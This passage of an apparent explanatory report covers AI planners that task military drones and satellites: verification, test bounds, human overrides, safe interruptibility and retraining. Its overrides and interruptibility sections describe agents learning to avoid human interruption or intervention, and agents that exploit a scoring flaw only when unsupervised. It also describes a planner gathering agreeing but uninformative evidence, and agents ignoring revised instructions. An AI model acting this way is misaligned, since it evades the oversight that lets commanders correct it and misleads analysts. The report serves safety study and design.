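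Brorholt and colleagues describe a line of cars in which each must stay less than 200 metres behind the one ahead without hitting it. Only the rearmost car's shield can guarantee this alone, because any other car has one behind it that might ram it and leave it unable to move. Once the car behind has a shield that prevents this, the next car's shield can also give the guarantee, so software can compute the shields one at a time from the back of the line. In their case studies, this took seconds instead of hours. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses agents that see only part of their surroundings, and reports no collisions in its tests with the better of two shields.

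The designers of these simulated problems wrote down all the rules. The shields' guarantees would be more likely to fail in a war. If an enemy shoots down drone 2 while drone 1 is away, area 1 has no drone, even though both shields worked as designed. The force would have to model the loss of a drone, which might mean keeping a third one nearby.

### What a proof about a neural network can cover

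Formal verification tries to prove that software obeys a rule for every input in a stated range. Suppose one unit of a neural network outputs 2a − b, or zero if the result is negative, and a and b each lie between 0 and 1. The output can't exceed 2, so a verifier can prove that it never reaches 3, which testing individual inputs could not do, however many were tested.

In a real network, the verifier carries such ranges through many layers, and they tend to become too wide. For example, if it treats the two x's in x − x as unrelated, it will calculate that the result lies between −1 and 1, when it is always 0. Splitting the range of x in half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. The best current tools repeatedly calculate bounds and split the problem in this way, but they may run out of time before they reach an answer.

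An annual competition tests how well tools can verify neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The winning tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved that the network follows the required rule in 1,982 problems and found an input that breaks the rule in 1,182.

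The size of the network matters less than the range of situations the proof covers:

| Network in the 2026 competition | Size | What the tools had to check |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 inputs, 13,000 parameters | Whether the advice obeys a rule throughout a set range of flight conditions |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2–6 variables, up to 4,000 parameters | Whether the system stays within its limits from every state in a bounded space |
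| Small vision transformers | Up to 76,000 parameters | Whether tiny changes to a given image change its label |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | Whether changes to the pixels of a given image change its label |

A proof about the classifier covers only images very close to the one the tool was given. The proofs that cover every state involve at most six variables. A useful proof about a planner would have to cover many situations and many variables at once. Two position coordinates and a fuel level for each of four drones make 12 variables, not counting the planner's maps of where targets may be. None of the problems Ladner and colleagues describe involves a planner that assigns sensors.

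The 2026 competition introduced a new format that can express rules about several networks together, which a proof about a team would need. But expressing such a rule is much easier than proving it, and both reports call neural network verification an open problem. In a separate set of 60,000 image problems, the winning tool failed to settle about 5% within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each problem. Verifiers also contain bugs, and the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though only one from the winner. They hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check.

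For now, a developer could realistically verify a small network inside a planner, such as one that decides when a drone must return to base. The rest of the planner needs shields and testing.

### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose a developer tests a planner on 3,000 assignments and sees no violations. The true violation rate may be zero, but it may also be low enough that the developer was lucky. If the rate is q, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably possible, which statisticians call a 95% upper bound:

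q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1% per assignment. The four-drone team makes 1,152 assignments a day, so the test can't rule out about one violation a day.

To rule out an average of one violation a year, the developer would need about 1.26 million clean trials, or three years of flying at the same rate. The same ratio holds for any period, so ruling out an average of one violation a month takes about three clean months.

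Reed and colleagues' results have the same limit. None of the 1,000 spacecraft simulated with a given policy and shield failed, which puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the probability of failure per three-orbit run.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The trials are independent.** If the 3,000 assignments come from ten missions, one day's weather or one enemy tactic may affect 300 of them together. In the worst case, the developer really has ten trials, and the upper bound is 26% per mission.
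- **The trials represent real use.** A planner can fail under conditions that the test left out, as VISTA did on an unfamiliar band of orbits.
- **The test detects every violation.** If it notices only half, the bound is about 0.2%, or two a day.
- **The developer fixed the number of trials in advance** and counted them all. Fixing a fault and reporting only the clean trials that follow is legitimate only if those trials are new ones.
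- **The planner in use is the one that was tested.** An update breaks this assumption, and so may a change to its partners.

Simulation makes it practical to run a million trials, but the resulting bound applies only to violations in the simulator. A few hundred real flights in varied conditions may reveal more about the planner than another million simulated ones. A runtime check, by contrast, can stop a violation no matter how rare it is, provided software can test the rule.

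### The director's claim about verification

In a May 2026 speech, Chris Scolese, the NRO's outgoing director, said that AI for satellite tasking was "relatively easy" to verify because the outcomes can be double-checked with tests. He thought AI for analysis was harder to verify because the software often combines data in real time, Breaking Defense reported.

Scolese's prepared text for the same speech, *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World’s Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities* (2026), makes a narrower claim than the spoken version suggests. It calls verification of tasking algorithms "straightforward" when this means testing that they meet their requirements and deliver the expected output, but adds that "proving they achieved optimal solutions remains difficult".

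Suppose a planner orders a satellite to photograph harbour A at 14:05, and a sharp picture of harbour A arrives. The staff can confirm that the satellite carried out the order and that the order broke no rule. To know whether it was the right order, they would have to know what the satellite would have seen at harbour B, which nobody photographed. Scolese is probably right about the narrow question of whether an order was carried out within the rules, though he gave no test results. But whether it was the right order may be as hard to verify as analysis.

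Developers can get closer to an answer in an exercise, where they know where every target is. With four drones and twelve areas, they can also compare the planner's choice at each step with the best of the 20,736 possible assignments. This comparison shows how well the planner maximises its score, but not whether the score reflects what the commander needs to know.

During operations, a force could send a small share of its flights to areas chosen at random. Using 5% of the four-drone team's assignments this way would give about 58 random looks a day. If 2% of them found something more important than what the planner had selected, the staff would learn of about one such miss a day. Random flights take sensor time away from known needs, which commanders may find hard to accept. Without them, the record mostly covers places where the planner had already predicted there was something to find.

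Tasking and analysis are also becoming harder to separate. Scolese wrote that the NRO was fielding a framework for AI agents that would coordinate actions across its systems. He expected "collection agents" to help monitor gaps in what the agency knows and drive collection to fill them. To identify a gap, such an agent has to interpret existing intelligence. If it misinterprets a report, the satellites may follow its orders exactly and still photograph the wrong port. Checking the tasking would therefore include the kind of checking that Scolese considered difficult.

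The NRO has built a set of processors called the Ultra Dense Environment to test AI models, including models for tasking and for combining data, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* (2026). Scolese, the NRO's director, said the agency was doubling the environment's capacity in the current fiscal year. More capacity allows more tests, but it doesn't provide missing images, such as the one of harbour B.

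### A second look, another sensor and the age of the data

Suppose drone 3's assignment was permitted and sensible, and its camera shows what looks like a missile launcher. An analyst who sees the report could still be more likely to be looking at some other vehicle. In an invented example, one vehicle in ten in the area is a launcher. From a single look, the drone recognizes a launcher 80% of the time and mistakes another vehicle for one 10% of the time. Among 100 vehicles, it would correctly report eight of the ten launchers and wrongly report nine of the 90 other vehicles as launchers, so only 47% of its launcher reports would be right.

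If a second look gives the same answer and its errors are independent of the first look's, the probability rises to 88%. But a wooden decoy that looked real in the first picture will probably look real in a second one taken by the same camera from the same angle, so the second picture adds almost no evidence.

Kalyanam, Pachter and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Human-Machine Teaming for a Sequential Inspection Operation*, built a system that chose when a second look was worthwhile. A drone with a camera flew over objects at known positions, and a human operator classified each one as a true or false target. The drone could make only a set number of revisits. Software decided whether to revisit each object, and from what altitude and angle, based on measurements of how often the operator made each kind of mistake under different viewing conditions.

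With this help, the operator had a false alarm rate of 5% and missed 12% of the true targets. Both rates were significantly lower than without the software's control of revisits. This is encouraging evidence for letting software choose the view while a person judges what it shows. In an earlier design by Pachter, Darbha and Chandler (2007), the operator also reported which way the object was facing and whether a distinguishing feature was visible, and the aircraft used these reports to decide whether to return.

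The result comes from one operator, and Kalyanam and colleagues claim only that others could conceivably improve as much. The software also relied on a model of that operator's errors, and the model might not fit someone who is new or tired. Even with a 5% false alarm rate, a large share of the alarms can be false when targets are rare. If ten of 100 objects were targets, the operator would on average correctly identify about nine of them and raise four or five false alarms. If only two were targets, nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false.

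An independent sensor can catch errors that another look through the same camera would repeat. A decoy that looks like a launcher may not emit a launcher's radio signals, so a signals aircraft could expose it. But two reports from different headquarters may both come from one drone's picture, and an analyst who counts them as independent sources will be overconfident, so each report should identify the original observation it relies on.

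Reports should also show when the sensor collected the data, not just when the report arrived. In the earlier example of a single request, processing and delivery took an hour. By then, a launcher that can drive at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 30 km of where it was seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After ten minutes, it could be anywhere within 5 km, an area of about 79 square kilometres. The search area grows with the square of the delay. An old report may still be accurate about a bridge, but a commander who wants to act on a vehicle's position needs a new observation.

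Delay complicates corroboration too. If a camera records a launcher at 09:00 and a radar detects one 15 km away at 09:40, the sensors may have detected one vehicle that moved or two different vehicles. Both reports are evidence of a launcher in the region, but neither confirms the location given in the other.

### When a planner seeks agreement

A planner that chooses the next view can also influence what the analyst concludes. After the first look in the invented example, there is a 47% chance that the vehicle is a launcher, and the only alternative is a crane truck. The drone can look again from the front or the side:

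| Next view | Looks like a launcher if it is one | Looks like a launcher if it is a truck | Chance of a confirming report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| Side | 80% | 10% | 43% |

The front view is nearly useless because the two vehicles look similar from there. But if the planner's reward counts confirmed sightings, it will choose the front view, which is twice as likely to produce one. Suppose three front views each produce a confirming report. Even if their errors are independent, the probability of a launcher rises only from 47% to 60%. An analyst who assumes each report is as informative as a side view would put it at 99.8%.

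This can happen even when the planner has working sensors and no intention to deceive. Each picture is genuine, and a log of the flights would show four separate observations that agreed.

A better reward would favour views that could change the analyst's mind, as the information-gain rule tested against VISTA would. The side view has an expected gain of about 0.40 bits and the front view only 0.04, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, so a planner following this rule would choose the side view. This works only if the planner has accurate figures for how often each view misleads, the kind of information Kalyanam and colleagues measured for their operator.

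Selective reporting can mislead an analyst even when every view is good. Suppose a planner returns to each suspicious vehicle up to five times, stops at the first look that seems to show a launcher, and sends the analyst only that picture. If each look has a 10% chance of mistaking a truck for a launcher, the chance of falsely reporting a truck within five looks is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

The remedy is to send the analyst every image, including those that showed nothing, along with the reason for choosing each view. If the first four images appeared to show a truck and the fifth a launcher, an analyst who initially assumed that one vehicle in ten was a launcher and saw only the fifth image would put the chance of a launcher at 47%. With all five images, the same analyst would put it at about 0.2%, provided the errors in the images were independent.

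## Overriding a planner that is running

An assignment can pass every check and still be wrong for a reason only a person knows. A person overrides a planner by cancelling or replacing its decision. There are several kinds of override, which differ in how much control they leave the planner.

| Override | What the person decides | What the planner still decides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one assignment | This drone will not do this task | Who fills the gap | Another drone takes the same task |
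| Force another assignment | This drone will do that task | Where the other drones go | A more important area loses its drone |
| Change the priorities | How much each area is worth | Every assignment | Many drones move at once |
| Freeze the plan | Nobody gets a new assignment | Small choices, such as where a camera points | New sightings get no response |
| Return to manual control | Every assignment | Nothing | One person has too much to do |

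An operator who takes back manual control of all four drones at once may control them worse than the planner did. One person would have to make 48 assignments an hour, and even three drones can be too many for an experienced operator. It would be more realistic to take back one drone, or to send two home before taking over the other two.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent's actions. It advises developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning, so that the agent can't tamper with them, and to offer steps that range from slowing the agent down to shutting it off. Reversal is often impossible in collection, since an operator can recall a drone but not the radar signal it has already sent. The consensus makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible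 for halting the agent and, where necessary, undoing its effects. For a drone team, that might be the unit that flies the aircraft rather than the staff who run the planner, so the two would have to agree in advance who does what.

An override should also stay in force until someone lifts it. *A Framework for Supporting Teamwork between Humans and Autonomous Systems* (DeKoven and Murphy, 2006) describes a design, aimed at US Army needs, that lets operators inspect and manually control the software's decisions. The software also estimates what the operator is doing and adjusts how much it does alone. Without a safeguard, a system like this could return a task to the planner just after a busy operator had taken it away.

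Language-model agents may not fully apply an override they receive. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six models by adding to, revising or withdrawing a request while the agents were working on a website. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. If a commander told such an agent to stop counting fishing boats, for example, the staff would also need to check the tasks it had already sent to the sensors.

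### One cancellation moves three drones

Suppose the four drones are watching areas 1 to 4, which are worth 10, 8, 6 and 5. Each drone has a 0.8 chance of detecting a target, so the team's score is 0.8 × 29 = 23.2. The operator learns that drone 1's noise could reveal a patrol in area 1, so the operator cancels the drone's assignment and sends it home.

The planner has no information about the patrol. Area 1 is still worth the most and now has no drone, so the planner moves drone 2 there from area 2, then drone 3 to area 2 and drone 4 to area 3. The patrol again has a noisy drone overhead, and area 4 has lost its coverage. If the three drones leave together and each flight takes four minutes, all four areas go unwatched for that time.

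The operator expected to lose area 1 and keep the others, for a score of 0.8 × 19 = 15.2. The planner's arrangement scores 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 once the drones arrive, which is a good result by the planner's own measure. The operator cancelled an assignment but should have closed area 1 to every drone until the patrol left. Drone 1 could then have moved to area 5, worth 4, while the others stayed where they were. That plan scores 18.4, slightly less than the planner's arrangement, but it protects the patrol.

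A learned policy's response may be harder to predict. If it trained only with four drones, it may not have learned to use three well.

### Previewing an override

The MIT planner's schedule comparison was a simple preview. Cummings and colleagues describe a display that showed how much ground the vehicles would search under each schedule and what share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would complete. If the vehicles couldn't fit in a task, it dropped back out of the plan.

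Totals like these might show that the team would complete fewer low-priority tasks, but not that it would abandon area 4 or send drone 2 over the patrol. A better preview would list every drone that would move and every area that would lose coverage, along with how long the gap would last and who had requested the coverage. It would also mark anything the operator could not undo, such as a border crossing.

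With a learned policy, the software would have to simulate the preview. It could start from the drones' current positions and run the policy 200 times with the override and 200 times without it. If area 4 were empty for more than ten minutes in 140 of the runs with the override and 20 of the runs without it, the operator would know that the override was likely to cause a gap. However, reading the forecast would take up some of the time allowed for a veto.

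### When waiting works better

Researchers who study robot swarms use the term "neglect benevolence" for cases in which a swarm does better if its operator waits before giving a new command. The robots continually adjust to one another, and a command that arrives before they have settled can leave them more disordered than a later one would.

Suppose four drones need six minutes to form a search line, and turning the finished line to a new direction takes four minutes. If the operator orders the turn after three minutes, the drones are still flying in different directions and need nine minutes to carry it out. That order finishes at minute 12, while an order at minute 6 finishes at minute 10. In general, an order given at time t finishes at t + c(t), where c(t) is the time needed to carry it out. Waiting helps only while c(t) falls faster than t rises. After minute 6, c(t) stays at four minutes,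 so each extra minute of waiting delays the finish by a minute.

This is a reason not to judge supervisors only by how quickly they step in. But it does not justify waiting when a drone is about to cross a border, because the harm would occur before the line formed.

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) measured a different drawback of overriding a planner, which appears after a person or safety system hands control back. They trained a policy to steer one simulated aircraft past ten others in a 20-metre square. The policy received the positions of at most three other aircraft at a time, with delays and gaps, so it relied on a memory of earlier observations. The researchers simulated pairs of flights from the same starting conditions, one without an override and one in which something other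 than the policy steered for one or two seconds.

In about 23% of the pairs, the interrupted flight failed and the uninterrupted one succeeded. In about 15%, only the interrupted aircraft collided after the policy had resumed control. These figures exclude pairs with a collision during the override or in the first 1.5 seconds afterwards, so they don't reflect a supervisor handing back control just before a crash.

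One long override did more damage than several short ones of the same total length. In a separate test, about 30% of pairs failed in this way after four half-second overrides, 37% after two one-second overrides, and 48% after a single two-second override. During an override, the policy's memory kept filling with observations from turns it had not chosen. When the researchers copied that memory into an undisturbed flight without moving the aircraft, the collision rate rose by 4.6%. Erasing the memory when the policy regained control made collisions more common, because it also erased useful information about the other aircraft.

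The remedy was to give the policy information about when something else had replaced its action, and separate ways of processing that information. The best version reduced collisions after handback by 74%. When a human operator steered during the overrides, such failures fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25%, though only one person took part, in 40 flights for each design.

This is good evidence that a safe override can be followed by an unsafe handback. It does not show that the overrides did more harm than good overall, because the main measure counts flights that an override spoiled but not flights that it saved. The simulation was also two-dimensional, and the policy controlled only one aircraft. Still, some learned planners for teams, including VISTA, also keep a memory of earlier steps. A force should therefore test both whether a planner obeys an override and how it behaves in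 the minutes afterward.

### When communications fail

If the radio link to the drones fails, the operator loses every kind of override. A planner that needs the operator's consent for each new assignment has to continue with its last one, while a planner that acts unless the operator vetoes it can proceed as if every new assignment were approved.

The MIT planner ran on the vehicles, so they could continue with their plan even if they lost contact with the ground. The engineers had decided that the vehicles would continue without contact, but the operator decided part of what they would do. Cummings and colleagues had the operator choose, before the mission, whether each vehicle would use spare time to stay near its last task or search for new targets.

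Doing nothing can be a bad choice. One of the overrides that Conrad and colleagues tested represented a lost link, during which the aircraft flew straight ahead. They compared pairs of flights, one interrupted and one uninterrupted. In about 23% of pairs, an interruption of only two seconds was followed by failure, while the uninterrupted flight succeeded.

Someone must also decide how long an approval lasts without contact. Suppose a commander approves the team's priorities at 10:00 to last until noon, and the link fails at 10:10. By 11:00 the planner will have made 40 more assignments under those priorities, even if the commander changed them at 10:15. If the approval expired after ten minutes without contact, the planner would make only eight before the drones turned back. But then an enemy could end the surveillance by jamming the link for ten minutes.

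A single time limit for every permission is probably a mistake. Permission to use a detectable radar could end as soon as the drone loses contact, while permission to watch a road with a camera could last until the drone needs its remaining fuel to get home. These limits belong in the plan that the commander approves. If they are only a software setting, a contractor may have chosen them years earlier without knowing anything about the mission.

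Overrides that reach only some of the drones are harder to handle. An operator might close area 1 to protect the patrol while drone 3 is behind a hill and doesn't receive the order. When the other drones leave, drone 3 detects that a valuable area has no drones in it and flies there. The operator's display should therefore show which drones have confirmed an override, and those drones should relay it to the others when they can.

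### What a planner learns from an override

Overrides can also affect a planner's later choices. Some planners keep learning during operations. Others have a fixed policy, but their developers may use the mission records to train the next version, which raises separate questions about approval. In both cases, handling overrides carelessly in training can teach the planner to avoid human intervention.

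*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching them from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

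They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during learning don't change what it eventually learns to do. In the long run, its own policy must be as good as the best policy for a world in which nobody would ever interrupt it again. They describe an interruption with three parts: a rule I for when it starts, a probability θ that it takes effect, and a substitute policy π′ that acts in the meantime. If π is the agent's own policy, its actual behaviour is

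θI × π′ + (1 − θI) × π

The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if people always stop it in the same place. The probability θ that a stop command works therefore has to start below 1 and rise towards 1 over time, so the stop button must sometimes fail during training. A force could accept such failures in a simulator but not on a real aircraft.

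Suppose watching area A is worth 10 and watching area B is worth 5. In 60% of visits to area A, a person cancels the watch as the drone arrives and orders it to leave, which earns nothing. Nobody interrupts at area B. The learned value of flying to area A depends on how the algorithm values the step after arrival.

Q-learning, a common algorithm, uses the value of the best action available at that step, whatever the drone did. The best action is to watch, so flying to A keeps its value of 10. Sarsa, another common algorithm, uses the value of the action the drone took. The drone watched 40% of the time and left 60%, so the value of flying to A falls to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. This is less than 5, so the planner stops proposing area A.

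The planner's avoidance of area A may be hard to correct. Once the planner stops visiting the area, it collects no new evidence there, and it may keep avoiding the area after the reason for the cancellations has gone. Its supervisors would see fewer overrides and could easily conclude that the planner had improved.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under their conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the records matter as well as the algorithm. Applied to the invented case, their analysis gives these results:

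| How the software values the next step | Action in the record | Learned value of flying to A | Planner proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available action | The one carried out ("leave") | 10 | A |
| Action the policy would have chosen | The one carried out ("leave") | 10 | A |
| Action the drone actually took | The one carried out ("leave") | 4 | B |
| Best available action | The one the planner proposed ("watch") | 4 | B |

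According to the record in the last row, the drone "watched" and earned nothing in 60% of visits, so watching itself appears to be worth only 4. A force could buy a Q-learning planner and still lose the protection because of how a contractor designed the log.

The answer of 4 is right if ice, not a person, made the drone turn back in 60% of visits. The planner should then learn to prefer area B. Langlois and Everitt found that the algorithms that ignored an off switch, and so never learned to disable it, also failed to avoid a hazard that made their later moves unreliable. Their analysis suggests handling both cases by recording the proposed action when the environment interferes and the action carried out when a person does.

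### When one drone learns from another's override

An override of one drone can also change what its partners learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The front car's passenger often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but is afraid to do so when the car behind is too close, so the car behind learns to follow closely. The passenger can still brake but no longer dares to, even when there is snow on the road.

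The original definition relies on each agent having a best policy, which in a team depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that people's interruptions leave each step of learning unchanged:

P(new values | current values, situation, action, θ) = P(new values | current values, situation, action)

The agents must also keep trying every combination of actions. Together, these conditions define dynamic safe interruptibility. Agents using Q-learning can meet these conditions if they observe everyone's actions, but not if they observe only their own, because then they can't tell whether a partner chose its action or a person overrode it.

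In the earlier example, two drones cover areas worth 10 and 6. When drone 1 covers the first area and drone 2 the second, the score is 12.8. Suppose an operator sends drone 1 to the second area 40% of the time. If drone 2 stays in the second area, the average score is 0.6 × 12.8 + 0.4 × 5.76 = 9.98. If it moves to the first, the average is 0.6 × 9.6 + 0.4 × 12.8 = 10.88. Drone 2 therefore learns to move, even though the operator never overrides it. When the overrides stop, both drones go to the first area and the score is 9.6.

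To fix this, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose signaling to every agent when a person has interrupted any of them, and leaving those steps out of the training data. Drone 2 would then learn only from the other 60% of steps, in which staying scores 12.8 and moving scores 9.6, so it would stay.

### What the remedy costs

Leaving out interrupted steps can discard a lot of data. If people interrupt each of four drones in 10% of steps, and interruptions are independent across drones, about 34% of the team's steps (1 − 0.9⁴) include at least one interruption.

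Deleting interrupted parts of the training record can also bias what remains. Suppose that on 10 of 100 flights to an area, an enemy radar locks on to the drone and the operator pulls it out. The other 90 flights contain no sign of danger, so a planner trained only on those would treat the area as safe. El Mhamdi and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that interruptions don't depend on how a step turned out, but real operators often intervene because something has just gone wrong. In a comment on the 2016 work quoted by the Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong warned that deleting parts of the training record can change an agent's behaviour "in unfortunate ways".

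Even without this bias, the planner may keep proposing what people reject. If it still assigns area A a value of 10, it will propose A every time, and people will cancel 60% of the visits. The force then gets 4 on average, when it could have had 5 from area B. If the planner proposes A ten times an hour, the operator must cancel about six of those visits. When people have a lasting reason to reject an area, closing it with a runtime check is better than canceling each visit.

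People can at least see repeated bad proposals. In one of Langlois and Everitt's simulations, a supervisor tested an agent and stopped it from doing the real task if it exploited a flaw in the scoring during the test. The algorithms that ignored interruptions kept trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Ordinary Sarsa switched to a less valuable task that nobody supervised. A method that searched only for the highest total reward behaved well in the test and then exploited the flaw in the real task. Each method produced the same result in all 100 of its training runs.

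Two studies from 2026 use interrupted steps instead of discarding them. Conrad and colleagues stopped their policy from learning that its own proposal had caused the result of an override, but kept the information about the world in those steps by using them to train its memory and its estimates of future reward. But their training overrides began at random times, so the experiment can't show whether a policy would learn to avoid places where people tend to intervene.

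Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, treat an intervention as evidence that the policy did something wrong. But a policy can avoid interventions without doing its job. In their example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground, and a policy trained only to avoid being stopped learns never to land. A collection planner trained this way might keep all its drones over an empty field because nobody would have a reason to intervene there.

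Their method penalises the policy for each intervention and for departing from an earlier policy that already encoded some knowledge of the task. Trained this way, the lander learned to land. They report consistent improvement even when interventions were rare or gave little information about what the policy should have done. The method depends on the earlier policy being useful. It would also be wrong to penalise the planner for an override unrelated to the quality of its choice, such as one made to protect a patrol that was not in its data.

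The training software can't make these distinctions unless the operator records why they intervened. A short menu might offer "bad choice", "danger in the area" and "temporary reason unknown to the planner". The first should count against the proposal, the second should stay in the data as a fact about the area, and the third should not affect what the planner learns. But people often override a planner when they are busiest, and an operator who picks the first item every time would teach the planner that its proposals were mistakes even when the override was meant to protect a patrol.

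## Retraining a planner and renewing its approval

When developers retrain a planner on its mission records, including the overrides, they produce a different planner, which the commander has not approved. How approval should work depends on how the planner learns.

A fixed planner keeps the same learned policy throughout its service. A planner retrained in batches also keeps the same policy during missions, but its developers replace it from time to time with a version trained on newer data. A planner with continuing learning adjusts its policy as it works.

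| | Fixed | Retrained in batches | Continuing learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the commander approved | One policy, for stated conditions | One version, for stated conditions | A starting policy, a learning method and limits on change |
| What can change without new approval | Only the situation around it | Only the situation, until the next version | The policy itself, within the limits |
| When approval should lapse | When conditions leave the stated range | Also with every new version | Also when the policy passes a limit, or after a set period |

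A commander can limit how far a planner's policy may change as it keeps learning, even though nobody can examine the future policy in advance. For example, software could test the planner on 1,000 saved situations every night. If the planner chose badly in more than 20 that it used to handle well, the software would stop the learning and restore an earlier version.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that systems that keep learning are not yet widespread and warns that their test results are only a "snapshot". In its example, a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might also keep it off bare earth. The guidebook also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. A collection planner that kept learning while it watched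 roads for six quiet months could lose its ability to search for missile launchers, and its supervisors might not find out until launchers appeared.

### When the situation changes but the planner doesn't

Approval can become outdated even if the planner doesn't change. In the example of two drones that each detect a target 80% of the time, with areas worth 10 and 6, the best plan sends one drone to each area. If the enemy starts covering its launchers with nets and the detection rate falls to 30%, sending both drones to the first area scores 10 × (1 − 0.7²) = 5.1, while splitting them scores 16 × 0.3 = 4.8. Sending both to the first area is better whenever the detection rate is below 40%, but a policy trained only at 80% may keep splitting them.

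Other changes can have similar effects. A commander may set a weight far above any used in training, or hills may block views that were clear in the simulator. A new partner may have incompatible habits. A new sensor may disrupt the policy, as happened when researchers swapped VISTA's sensor labels. The Department of Defense gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and was designed for a low-intensity conflict, but is later needed where GPS doesn't work.

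An approval should therefore list the conditions the tests covered, such as weights from 1 to 20, three types of sensor, open country and working GPS. Raising an area's weight from 6 to 10 would then be routine, but raising it to 40 would need a new test. If the planner passed, the commander could extend the approval without retraining. Enemy tactics are harder to list, because the staff may learn of a change only after the planner has begun to fail.

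### An update, step by step

Suppose analysts find netted launchers in satellite images of places that the four drones had already searched, and the developer offers to retrain the planner. One reasonable procedure, with a proposed signature for each step, would be:

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the reason and the data | An update with no clear purpose, or unsuitable data | Gaps in the data that nobody suspects | Collection manager |
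| Retrain | Training that fails to improve the score | Faults in the score itself | Developer |
| Repeat the old tests | New errors in familiar situations | Errors in new situations | Independent testers |
| Test the whole team, including its operators | Clashes between drones and misplaced trust | Partners and enemy tactics absent from the test | Independent testers |
| Run beside the old version, without authority | Disagreements on real data | The results of choices that no drone carried out | Collection manager |
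| Release to a few units | Problems in real use | Rare faults, and faults that need many units | Commander who approves the collection plan |
| Monitor | Changes in whatever the staff measures | Slow changes and unmeasured faults | Collection manager |
| Revert if a limit is crossed | Whether the problem ends with the old version back in control | Harm already done | Duty officer, alone |

The duty officer should be able to revert to the previous version without another signature, because a faulty planner keeps making assignments while the officer waits for permission. Returning to the new version should need the commander's approval again.

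A record of why the planner was retrained, and on what data, lets a later investigator find out what changed. A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 requires a record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets that developers use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction concerns code written with AI help, but a retrained planner needs the same kind of record. The staff should also check where the retraining data came from, since the old planner's records hold few examples from areas it neglected.

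Retraining on identical data can produce a different policy. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), testers should allow for this. Approval should therefore cover one trained file, not the method that produced it. The manual also requires an independent test dataset that the developers never see. Without one, a developer who repeats the same tests for every version may produce a planner that does well mainly on those tests.

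The team test has to cover mixtures of versions, since a failed radio link could leave some drones with the old version. Two versions and four interchangeable drones make five possible teams. If each drone has a different sensor, there are 16, and a third version raises that to 81. Software that blocks the launch of a mixed team may be simpler. In that case, the force should release an update to whole teams, not to one drone in each.

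In "shadow mode", the old planner controls the drones while the new version receives the same data and records what it would have done. If the two planners disagree on 10% of assignments, the staff has about 115 disagreements a day to examine, which takes nearly three hours at 90 seconds each.

Shadow mode is better at testing single choices than sequences. After the first disagreement, the new planner receives data from a route it would not have chosen. Each drone gets 12 assignments an hour, so if the two versions agree on 90% of assignments and disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on all 12 is 0.9¹², or about 28%. If the policy has a memory, it also fills with the results of another planner's choices, much as it does during an override. Poor performance in shadow mode could therefore come partly from the test itself.

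Releasing the planner to a few units first shows how it and its operators behave when its choices have real consequences. One team flying around the clock makes 8,064 assignments in a week. Even if none of them is a violation, the zero-failure bound still allows an underlying rate of about three violations a week.

Reverting also has limits. The old version still can't find netted launchers, and it may not accept data from a sensor that the force has installed since. The operators, who may have just adjusted to the new version, have to adjust again.

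### Watching for drift

Drift is a gradual change in the data a planner receives or in how well it performs. The staff can watch for it in the planner's inputs, such as the amount of cloud; in its choices, such as how often it leaves area 1; and in results, such as how many sightings analysts confirm. Changes in inputs usually give the earliest warning but may be harmless. Results matter more but take longer to arrive, and may never arrive for areas that no drone visited.

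When a planner keeps learning, the nightly test on saved situations helps to find out why results in the field have got worse. The situations don't change, so if the planner's answers do, its policy must have changed. If its answers stay the same, the weather, the sensors or the enemy are more likely causes.

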